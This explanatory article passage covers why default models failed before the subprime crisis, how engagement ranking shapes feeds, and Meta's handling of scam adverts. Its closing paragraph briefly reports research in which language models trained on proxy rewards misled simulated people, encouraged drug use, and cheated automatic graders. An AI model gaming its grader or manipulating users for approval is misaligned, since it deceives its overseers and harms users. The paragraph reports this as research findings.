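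Cheaper funding could also explain riskier lending, because it can make a doubtful borrower worth accepting. But a lender that knowingly accepted such borrowers would have charged them more, so rates would have varied more among borrowers with the same credit score. More accurate credit scores could explain why lenders relied on them more, but not why a default model based on those scores got worse. According to the 2015 abstract, a loan's interest rate also became a poorer predictor of default as securitisation increased.

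In their main test, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to about 268,000 loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common. The model estimated the chance of default within two years from the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the type of loan and the amount of documentation. They then applied it unchanged to later loans. The model's average prediction is the actual default rate minus its average error.

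| Year of loan | Actual defaults | Predicted defaults | Share of defaults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16.0% | 12.0% | 25% |
| 2002 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 33% |
| 2003 | 11.9% | 6.9% | 42% |
| 2004 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 56% |
| 2005 | 21.1% | 6.4% | 70% |
| 2006 | 33.2% | 7.7% | 77% |

Between 2001 and 2004, the predicted default rate halved, but the actual rate fell by only about an eighth. One likely reason is that the average credit score rose from 611 to 639, which made the loans look safer. Over the same years, the share of loans with little or no proof of income rose from 26% to 41%.

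The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003, they were also larger for loans with low documentation. When Rajan and colleagues refitted separate models each year using all earlier loans, the average error for 2006 was 20.1 percentage points for low-documentation loans and 9.8 for fully documented ones. This pattern is consistent with a loss of soft information, because payslips and tax returns record some of what a loan officer would otherwise have to find out.

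As a check, the same method was used to predict defaults on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. Default rates were 11% and 12%, and the average errors were below 1 percentage point and not statistically distinguishable from zero. A model of this kind could therefore predict defaults on the next year's loans reasonably well while lenders' behaviour stayed much the same.

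The rating agencies seem to have missed the change or ignored it. In the 2005 and 2006 loan pools that Rajan and colleagues examined, the amount of protection beneath the AAA tranches was almost unrelated to how far the old model underpredicted defaults. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its own model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

### The cutoff at a score of 620

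A comparison across years can pick up anything else that changed over time. In the published version of their study, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) instead compare loans that almost identical borrowers received in the same period. They use a rule of thumb against lending to borrowers with credit scores below 620. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* traces this rule to 1990s research by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. That research linked about half of all defaults to borrowers below that score.

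Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same rule, which made a loan at 621 easier to sell than one at 619. Their data cover more than a million securitised home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, there were more than twice as many just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above the cutoff should have been slightly safer, but they were 10–25% more likely to default within two years. The average default rate was 5%, so the difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

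For fully documented loans, the number of loans jumped at a score of 600, and default rates on either side of that score did not differ significantly. Keys and colleagues also studied New Jersey and Georgia, where laws against predatory lending affected how easily lenders could sell these loans. The differences at 620 shrank while the states strictly enforced the laws and returned soon after the laws were repealed.

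Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, reject this reading of the cutoff. They trace the rule to guidelines for the lenders who approve loans, not for the investors who buy them. A lender following the guidelines would screen an applicant with a score of 619 more closely whether or not it planned to sell the loan. It would then make fewer loans just below 620, and those loans would default less often. Bubb and Kaufman find that lenders change their screening at such cutoffs even where the chance of securitisation stays the same.

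A count of securitised loans can't show whether loans above the cutoff were easier to sell. Suppose lenders make 100 loans just below the cutoff and 200 just above it, and sell 90% of each group. The number of securitised loans doubles from 90 to 180, although each loan is equally likely to be sold. Keys and colleagues had no data on unsold loans, so they inferred the ease of selling from the count. In reply to an earlier version of this criticism, they said it wrongly combined loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The state laws are some evidence for their view, but a law against predatory lending can also directly change how lenders treat applicants.

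The objection makes the cutoff much weaker evidence about securitisation. But both sides agree that lenders screened differently on either side of 620, and this matters for default models. Among low-documentation borrowers with nearly the same score, the more carefully screened group defaulted less. The default risk at a given credit score therefore depends on how carefully the lender checked the borrower.

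### How much was due to house prices?

In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) put most of the blame on a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. Borrowers who can't make their payments can usually sell the house and repay the loan if prices have risen, but not if they have fallen far enough. A model fitted during a boom may therefore underpredict defaults in a slump, even if lenders screen borrowers as carefully as before. Earlier work by Gerardi and co-authors, which Rajan and colleagues cite, found that analysts could have foreseen how much foreclosures would rise if prices fell, but thought a fall unlikely.

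The banks' behaviour supports this view. If insiders had known that the loans were bad, they should have sold as many as possible. Diamond and Rajan point out that banks kept large amounts of mortgage securities, including AAA tranches that they could easily have sold, and infer that bankers thought them good investments. They also note that traders could earn bonuses on the extra yield without setting aside reserves for a rare loss, much as fund managers profit from hidden tail risk. These bonuses may have helped the belief last longer.

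Rajan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of house prices by giving their model each state's price changes over the next two years, which no forecaster could have known.

| Average underprediction, in percentage points | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Model fitted once, to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted on all earlier years | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices known | 4.9 | 6.1 |

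Giving the refitted model future house prices removed about two-fifths of its error for 2005 loans and three-fifths for 2006 loans. Weaker screening may not explain all of the remaining error. The model had learned the effect of house prices mostly from years when they were rising, so it had to extrapolate to a fall, and state averages hide local slumps. But refitting was easier in this test than it would have been in real life, because the two-year outcomes of 2005 loans were not complete until 2007, too late to use in judging applicants in 2006.

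Loans from 2004 provide better evidence that something besides house prices was involved. Kiefer and Mayock (2020) report in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* that, for a broader set of home purchase loans made that year, house prices in the borrowers' counties rose by 21% on average over the next two years and unemployment rates fell by 16%. Mortgage rates rose by 9%, which may have hurt some borrowers with adjustable loans. Even in these mostly favourable conditions, the subprime model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 missed more than half of the defaults.

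But Kiefer and Mayock's main results show that default models also fail without a boom in private securitisation. They took millions of American mortgages of all kinds made from 2004 to 2016, fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults on loans from each of the other years. A logistic model fitted to 2006 home purchase loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37%. It still underpredicted them by 12% when later house prices, interest rates and unemployment were included. The errors were smaller in calmer times. Predictions from the model fitted to 2012 loans were between 20% too low and 5% too high for loans made from 2013 to 2016.

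Kiefer and Mayock also tried a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees. It can learn much more complicated relationships than a logistic model, so it should have done better if the older models had failed because they were too simple. Its predictions for other years were usually worse than the logistic model's. They suggest that it had less of an advantage because the data contained few variables, most of which affect default risk in one direction. Their loan data end in 2016, so the comparison doesn't cover the newest credit models.

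Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures to changes in how well a borrower's details at the start of a loan predict later default. A small down payment, for example, is much riskier just before a slump. Among home purchase loans made in 2007, borrowers with no down payment were about 18 percentage points more likely to default than those who had put down more than 40%. For 2016 loans, the difference was 0.9 points.

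Private securitisation had almost vanished by then, falling from 42% of new first mortgages in 2006 to 2% in the first nine months of 2019. Kiefer and Mayock therefore find it an unsatisfying explanation for the models' failures. However, lenders still passed 61% of new mortgages in 2019 to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the government-backed programme Ginnie Mae, so their incentives had not fully returned to those of a lender that keeps its loans. Weaker screening would also only make models predict too few defaults, whereas models fitted to crisis-era loans later predicted far too many. Changes in the economy must explain much of the general instability.

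House prices and weaker screening probably both contributed to the failure of default models in subprime lending before 2007. House prices probably explain much of the extreme error for 2005 and 2006 loans. Weaker screening better explains why lenders came to base rates on the reported variables and why the model was already failing on 2004 loans. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each contributed, or that securitisation alone caused the crisis.

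### When a prediction changes what it predicts

This failure is an example of the *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in a 1976 paper. A statistical relationship estimated under one policy depends partly on how people behaved under that policy. If a new policy changes their behaviour, the relationship may no longer hold, so it can't reliably predict the new policy's effects. Uday Rajan, who co-wrote the subprime study, says in the University of Michigan's *Subprime mortgage crisis* that new incentives change "the link between the data and predicted outcomes".

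Goodhart's law applies when people target a measure, whereas the Lucas critique covers any change in policy or incentives. Both apply to subprime lending. Selling loans changed lenders' incentives by reducing the reward for careful screening, and the reported variables became targets because they determined the price of the loans.

Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer record can make predictions worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently. If a model is trained on five years with a 5% default rate and one year with a 12% rate, with the same number of loans each year, it will predict about 6.2%, which is wrong for both kinds of lending. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of economic conditions generally made logistic models more stable but did little for the random forest. These findings are compatible because a mix helps with recurring booms and slumps, if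 the data include some of them, but can't show the effect of an incentive that lenders have never had before.

Machine learning researchers study a closely related problem called *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when using it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's error on a case $z$. A model $\theta^*$ is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

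$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Suppose investors pay more for loans when the predicted default rate is low, and lenders respond by accepting weaker applicants. Let the actual default rate, in per cent, be $14 - 0.4\theta$, where $\theta$ is the predicted rate. A prediction of 5% leads to 12% defaults. If the developer retrains the model to predict 12%, investors pay less, lenders become stricter and defaults fall to 9.2%. Further rounds give 10.3% and then 9.9%, approaching a stable point at 10%. If each point of predicted risk changed actual defaults by more than one point, the swings would grow. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges when the model affects the data weakly enough and the error function meets certain conditions.

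A stable model can still be a poor safeguard. At a default rate of 10%, the model predicts correctly, but twice as many borrowers default as under the careful lender's 5%. Retraining also takes time, because each round must wait for new borrowers to repay or default. Regulators face the same difficulty when they use default models to set how much capital a bank must hold. Rajan and colleagues conclude that banks' responses can undermine such rules.

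### Too few crises to learn from

Default models would have trouble with financial crises even if lenders never changed their behaviour, because crises are rare and most financial data describe ordinary conditions. Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, estimates that a crisis occurs about once every 43 years. If the chance is the same each year and independent of the past, the probability that a record contains no crisis is 79% for ten years of data and 49% for thirty.

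Records from several countries would contain more crises but might still be a poor guide to the next one. Danielsson argues that crises share basic causes, such as heavy borrowing and a shortage of ready cash, but differ in their details. Banks and authorities also don't reveal how they will react to stress until it happens. He calls the result "wrong way risk", because an AI system has the least information about the situations where its decisions matter most.

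Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. They call AI "history-constrained" and warn that its difficulty with unforeseen extreme events could lead to excessive risk-taking. They rank this low among the features of AI that could worsen a crisis, well below the difficulty of monitoring AI systems and dependence on a few providers. Both works make a general argument about AI in finance and don't measure how much worse a particular credit model performs in a crisis.

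Once loan records include a crisis, a model fitted to them can predict too many defaults instead of too few. Kiefer and Mayock's logistic model, fitted to home purchase loans from 2007, overpredicted defaults on 2015 loans by 363%. It predicted that about 6.6% of those borrowers would default, but only 1.4% did. A lender using that model in 2015 would have turned away many people who could repay.

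## How do feeds and advertising systems treat harmful content that earns money?

A social media company finds out within seconds whether somebody clicked on a post, but it may never find out whether the post misled them or cost them money. It therefore ranks posts largely by *engagement*, meaning clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, as a proxy for what users value. Experiments suggest that ranking by engagement favoured hostile political posts on at least one large platform, though its effects on people's attitudes have been small or undetectable. The evidence from advertising is more direct, because internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, show how much it expected to earn from scams and what its managers did about them.

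### How a feed ranks posts

Twitter, now called X, published much of its ranking code in 2023 and described the steps in an article, *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*. When a user opened the app, the software first picked about 1,500 candidates from hundreds of millions of posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. For each candidate, a neural network estimated the probability that the user would take actions such as liking, reposting or replying. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed weight, added up the results for each post and sorted the posts by their totals. It then removed posts from blocked accounts, spread out posts by the same author and mixed in adverts.

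The table applies some of the weights Twitter published to two imaginary posts. The probabilities are made up.

| Action | Weight | Holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Repost | 1 | 0% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Mute, block or ask to see less | −74 | 0% | 0.2% |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0.01% |
| **Total score** | | **0.12** | **0.25** |

The insult gets fewer than half as many likes but ranks higher because it draws more replies, and an angry reply counts as much as a friendly one. The negative weights guard against this. If the chance of a mute or block doubled to 0.4%, the insult's score would fall to 0.10 and the photo would rank higher. But this works only when users recognise the harm and react straight away. Someone who believes a fraudulent post has no reason to report it until they have lost money.

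Each time the software shows a post, it records what the user did, and developers train the next version of the network on these records. Posts that the old version ranked too low to be seen leave no record, just as a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A user who clicks on one political quarrel may get more of them, and soon there is plenty of data on how this user responds to quarrels but almost none on how they respond to gardening posts. Developers can reduce the problem by showing some posts at random, which fills in missing clicks but doesn't reveal which clicks people later regretted.

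### Why clicks can misstate what people want

A platform that wanted to make its users happy could still fail to do so if it observed only their engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this with a model in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Each user has an impulsive mind, which wants the next item if it is immediately appealing, and a reflective mind, which considers whether the time would be better spent elsewhere. The reflective mind decides only when the user feels no impulse to continue. A long session can therefore mean that the content was valuable or just that it was hard to stop viewing.

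In a simplified version, suppose each visit starts with messages from friends that are worth 3 units to the user. A stream of posts follows, and each one leaves the user 0.4 units worse off because they would rather have spent the time on something else. After each post, the user continues with probability $p$, so an average visit contains $1/(1-p)$ posts.

| Chance of continuing | Average posts per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
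|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 86% | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 10 | −1.0 |

As posts become harder to put down, engagement rises and the value of the visit falls. In the last row, the user decides on reflection that the app isn't worth opening, and quits. Kleinberg and colleagues find the same pattern in their fuller model, where changes can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly go "cold turkey". A company that tested each change for two weeks would probably approve every change except the last.

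Engagement can also rise because the posts have become more valuable, which also benefits the user. The click data can look identical in both cases, so the platform needs other evidence to tell them apart. The model doesn't show how often engagement misleads real platforms.

### How producers adapt

Ranking also changes what people write. In 2018 Facebook gave more weight to comments and reshares, hoping to encourage conversations between friends. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described the results in a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead.* One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of negative posts in its output from 50% to 80%. This is one party's estimate of its own behaviour, but it shows how a professional producer can respond to new weights.

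Ordinary users may adapt without any such plan. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Users who received more likes and reposts for expressing outrage tended to express more of it later. This pattern could have other causes, such as a news story that made people both angrier and more generous with likes. But the researchers found a similar effect in experiments with a simulated social network, which makes it more credible that the likes and reposts increased the outrage.

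Producers can also respond by improving their work. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who can put effort into quality, attention-grabbing tricks or both. Quality and tricks tend to occur together because users won't put up with tricks unless the content is worth something. In this model, ranking by engagement can still leave users worse off than recommending content at random, because creators may add enough tricks to cancel the benefits of higher quality.

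This adaptation is hard to study in an experiment. If researchers change the feeds of 20,000 people on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, politicians and publishers have no reason to change what they post.

### Experiments on political content

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users and collected posts that the algorithm had chosen for each user and the latest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets. Among the political posts, 62% of those chosen by the algorithm expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%.

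Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but they did not prefer its political posts, which also made them feel worse about the other side. Engagement therefore seems to have been a tolerable proxy for what participants wanted on most subjects, but not on politics. Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the posts by what participants said they wanted to see, which reduced anger and hostility but may have strengthened echo chambers. The study measured immediate reactions to individual posts, so it cannot show whether the algorithm changed anyone's views.

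A much larger experiment did measure political views. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, and for three months a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order. That group spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on political polarisation, knowledge of politics or other main attitudes.

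On the chronological feed, Facebook users saw less uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. The usual algorithm had apparently been limiting some of those posts. The experiment therefore compared two feeds with different faults, and the effects of more misinformation and less incivility may partly have cancelled out.

Two companion experiments changed narrower features of the Facebook feed. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions*, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts. People saw less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and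 also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected to the main experiment because Meta made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, which reduced the spread of unreliable news while the study was running. The comparison group therefore did not see Facebook's normal feed for the whole study. This makes the findings about misinformation less representative of ordinary times, but it doesn't explain why people's attitudes stayed the same in all three experiments.

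Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find an effect in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up the feed for some participants and down for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in American attitudes. That is a notable effect for ten days, though it may not last or grow.

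These findings are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues sharply changed one kind of post and left the rest of the feed alone, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. Milli and colleagues also found a moderate difference, of eight more hostile posts per hundred political posts. A user who reads mostly about sport and family might see only a few extra hostile posts a week, perhaps too few to change any measured attitude.

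An experiment that only turns an algorithm off may miss effects that began years earlier. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from 2023 with almost 5,000 American users. People who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards more conservative views on several issues, but those who switched the other way did not shift in the opposite direction. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear in the chronological feed. Neither switch significantly changed people's feelings about the opposing party, which is closer to what Guess and colleagues found.

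### Scam advertising at Meta

People disagree about which political posts are harmful, but fraudulent adverts are a simpler case because the victims lose money and the platform earns some. In November and December 2025, Reuters published articles based on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud, which earned about $7 billion a year.

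Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts. He said the company had later arrived at a lower figure but declined to provide it. The $16 billion also includes illegal gambling and banned medical products, so it overstates revenue from scams alone. The $7 billion is a better guide to scam revenue, though it is also an internal estimate.

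Scammers can often afford to outbid honest businesses because the money they take from victims pays for their adverts. Suppose a shop earns $1 from each click on its advert, while a fake investment scheme takes $3,000 from one in every thousand people who click, an average of $3 per click. In an auction that considers only bids and predicted clicks, the scheme can pay up to three times as much as the shop to reach the same user. Meta's auction also considers other factors, including the estimated chance that an advertiser is a fraudster.

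Personalisation adds to the problem. Meta's system selects adverts to match people's interests and treats clicks as a sign of interest. According to the documents, people who click on scam adverts are therefore likely to see more of them. Many of these people probably find such offers believable, so the system can direct scams towards likely victims without needing to identify anyone as vulnerable.

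Horwitz bought test adverts offering a 10% return every week, which would compound to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software suggested ten new versions, with AI-generated people and text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It recommended that he authorise all of them, so that it could test each one and spend his money on whichever performed best. He declined, but his original adverts still reached more than 20,000 people. In this test, Meta's tool searched for the most effective version of an advert that Meta's own rules prohibited, though a single test can't show how often this happens.

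### Bans, higher prices and a limit on lost revenue

Meta's automated systems flagged many of the advertisers responsible for fraud. But the company banned an advertiser only if the systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. To see how strict this is, let $p$ be the probability of fraud, $H$ the harm from leaving a fraudster on the platform and $B$ the harm from banning an honest business. A ban does less expected harm than inaction when

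$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

A threshold of 95% is right only if $B$ is 19 times as large as $H$. If each of 100 advertisers had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 would be fraudsters, and the rule would ban none of them. Meta was also lenient in other ways. A small advertiser could promote financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes.

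Meta charged likely scammers who fell below the threshold higher prices, which it called "penalty bids". Suppose the shop from the earlier example bids $1, the scheme bids $3 and the winner pays just enough to beat the other bid. Without a penalty, the scheme wins and pays $1. If the auction counts only half of the scheme's bid, the scheme still wins, but now pays $2. If the auction counts only a quarter, the shop wins. A penalty too small to keep the scam out can therefore raise Meta's income from it.

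Uren (2025) argues in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* that the higher prices are as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky adverts as to deter scammers. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If so, Meta lost more revenue from deterred advertisers than it gained from higher prices, which counts against the idea that the policy was mainly a way to profit from fraud. The tests don't show that higher prices worked better than a lower threshold for bans would have.

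In the first half of 2025, managers also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from legitimate adverts that the team blocked by mistake counted towards this limit. According to a document from November 2024, scam adverts with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a public figure, brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The limit was less than 4% of that amount.

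The two figures are not quite comparable, because when Meta removes an advert, another usually takes its place and the company loses only the difference in price. If the replacements paid 90% as much, Meta could remove $1.35 billion worth of scams and lose $135 million. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, though the manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta's targets partly support Stone. The company planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and other banned adverts from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That fall of 2.8 percentage points is about 19 times the 0.15% figure, although replacement adverts could make up much of the lost revenue.

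Stone also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025. Both numbers are imperfect measures of fraud. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers who had messaged users. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questions how much a fall in reports means when Meta has failed to act on so many, and people may well stop reporting scams if nothing happens. Removals can also rise simply because scammers are submitting more adverts.

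### Banned adverts from China

Meta's Chinese business is a rough before-and-after test of stricter enforcement. China blocks Meta's platforms, but Chinese companies can still use them to advertise to people abroad, which earned Meta over $18 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a dedicated team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024.

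The team was then told to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a document that refers to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Meta disbanded the team and again allowed new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms. By mid-2025, banned adverts had climbed back to about 16% of Chinese revenue. Several policies changed together, so the figures can't show how much the team achieved, but they show that Meta could halve that share within months.

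Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), he said the change in strategy was an instruction to teams to redouble their efforts against fraud worldwide instead of concentrating on particular markets. However, according to a February 2025 document that Reuters saw, managers' goal was to "maintain the % of global harm" from China, and they no longer aimed to bring Chinese adverts up to the standard of those from elsewhere.

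Money also affected decisions about individual accounts. In May 2025, staff found that 800 Chinese advertising accounts had sold $28 million of adverts that broke the rules in the previous month. More than three-quarters of the spending came through partner agencies whose adverts stayed online until a person reviewed them. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total, and first checked that colleagues working on advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said the figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

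### A search test and a rule for one country

Regulators in Japan judged Meta partly by searching its Ad Library, a public database of its adverts. Meta feared they were considering making it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names Japanese users searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the suspicious adverts they found. Soon the searches turned up none on some days. Japan did not require verification, and Meta used the method in other countries.

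This is an example of Goodhart's law. Before Meta copied the searches, their results gave regulators a rough idea of how common scams were. If the searches covered 5% of scam adverts and staff deleted only those, a regulator running the same searches would find none, even though 95% remained. Stone replied that the practice is not misleading because it removes the adverts from the platforms as well as from the library. The deleted adverts are gone from both, but the search results no longer indicate how many other scam adverts remain.

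In Taiwan, regulators did require verification, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advert. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its entire profit there, and the company complied. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry reports much larger falls over a year, including 96% for investment scams, but it had also introduced other measures, such as its own AI system for scanning adverts.

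Many scammers were advertising in several countries at once, so when the rules blocked their adverts in Taiwan, Meta's software showed them more often elsewhere. The company recovered much of the lost revenue. Staff recognised that the harm would move too, and concluded that verification had to apply worldwide to reduce scams overall. Meta estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided to verify advertisers only where the law required it. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of revenue now comes from advertisers Meta considers verified.

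### What the software did and what managers decided

The Meta case combines automated optimisation with ordinary business decisions, and blaming "the algorithm" for all of it would be wrong.

| Stage | What the software did | What managers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Estimated the chance of fraud | To ban only at 95% certainty |
| Auction | Charged likely scammers more | To use higher prices below that threshold |
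| Personalisation | Showed more scams to people who clicked on them | To rank adverts by users' apparent interests |
| Chinese agencies | Flagged suspicious adverts | To keep them online until a person reviewed them |
| Verification in Taiwan | Moved blocked adverts to other countries | Not to verify advertisers worldwide |

Optimising for clicks and revenue, with no penalty for fraud, was enough to make the software show scams to the people most likely to click and move scams out of Taiwan. But managers learned of these effects and had ways to reduce them. They weighed the cost of doing so against the likely penalties. According to the November 2024 document, revenue from the legally riskiest scams almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement", and leadership decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denies that this was company policy.

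This failure differs from the mortgage default models' failure, which was to predict too few defaults. Meta's detectors often identified the fraud, but the company set a high threshold for acting on it. Some of its safeguards were also out of date. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke the company's written rules. The rest, which included fake concert tickets and false job adverts, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

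### Courts and regulators

American courts have so far treated writing an advert differently from promoting it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what other people publish. *Bouck v. Meta* concerned adverts that lured people into buying nearly worthless shares. In March 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated some of the text and images. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces part of the ruling, including a reference to at least 86 versions of adverts featuring one person.

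In a related case about how Meta's algorithms had amplified scam adverts, the court accepted the Section 230 defence, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost too, because the court found that federal securities law overrode their claims. Neither case established whether Meta's tools had contributed to the fraud.

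A Frankfurt court took a stricter view of ranking. Scammers had used the name and founder of a German financial website in their adverts, and the website reported about 260 cases to Meta in August 2024. According to TRT Haber's *Alman mahkemesi, Meta’yı platformlarındaki "dolandırıcılık amaçlı reklamlar"dan sorumlu tuttu*, the court held that Meta controls what users see through its algorithms and automated auctions, so it could not claim the exemption that EU law gives to platforms that merely host other people's content. The court ordered Meta to stop the adverts, pay compensation and disclose what it had earned from them.

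American public authorities have started to sue as well. Santa Clara County in California filed a case in May 2026, and in October Rhode Island became the first state to sue. The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements* that Meta helped scammers design their adverts and used its data to find vulnerable people. These allegations are unproven, and both suits draw on the Reuters articles, so neither independently confirms the reporting. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year.

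US states have also acted against feeds designed for engagement. Horwitz and Paul report that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all states that it had designed its platforms to addict children. A federal judge has declined to block a California law that restricts personalised feeds, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*.

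The largest potential penalty for scam adverts is in Europe. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* that Meta appeared to have broken the EU's main law on large online platforms. It found that millions of scam adverts had been shown billions of times in the EU. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), Meta had listed scam adverts as a risk in four consecutive annual reports, and the Commission saw little change in the risk over that time. Meta rejects the findings and can still contest them.

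If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. That revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so the maximum fine would be over $12 billion. When Meta's staff compared fines with the income from scams, they had expected penalties of up to $1 billion. A fine near the maximum would exceed the $7 billion a year that they estimated Meta earned worldwide from higher-risk scam adverts.

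## What do language models do when they are trained or run on a proxy reward?

Language models can write the adverts and posts that platforms rank, and developers can train them on the response they get. Researchers have done this with simulated customers, voters and users. Some of the models misled people slightly more often, and one learned to encourage drug use among the few users who would approve. Models trained against automatic graders have learned to cheat the grader, and some then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Researchers deliberately included a weakness in most of these experiments, so the results are better evidence of what proxy rewards can cause than of how often they cause it in products.

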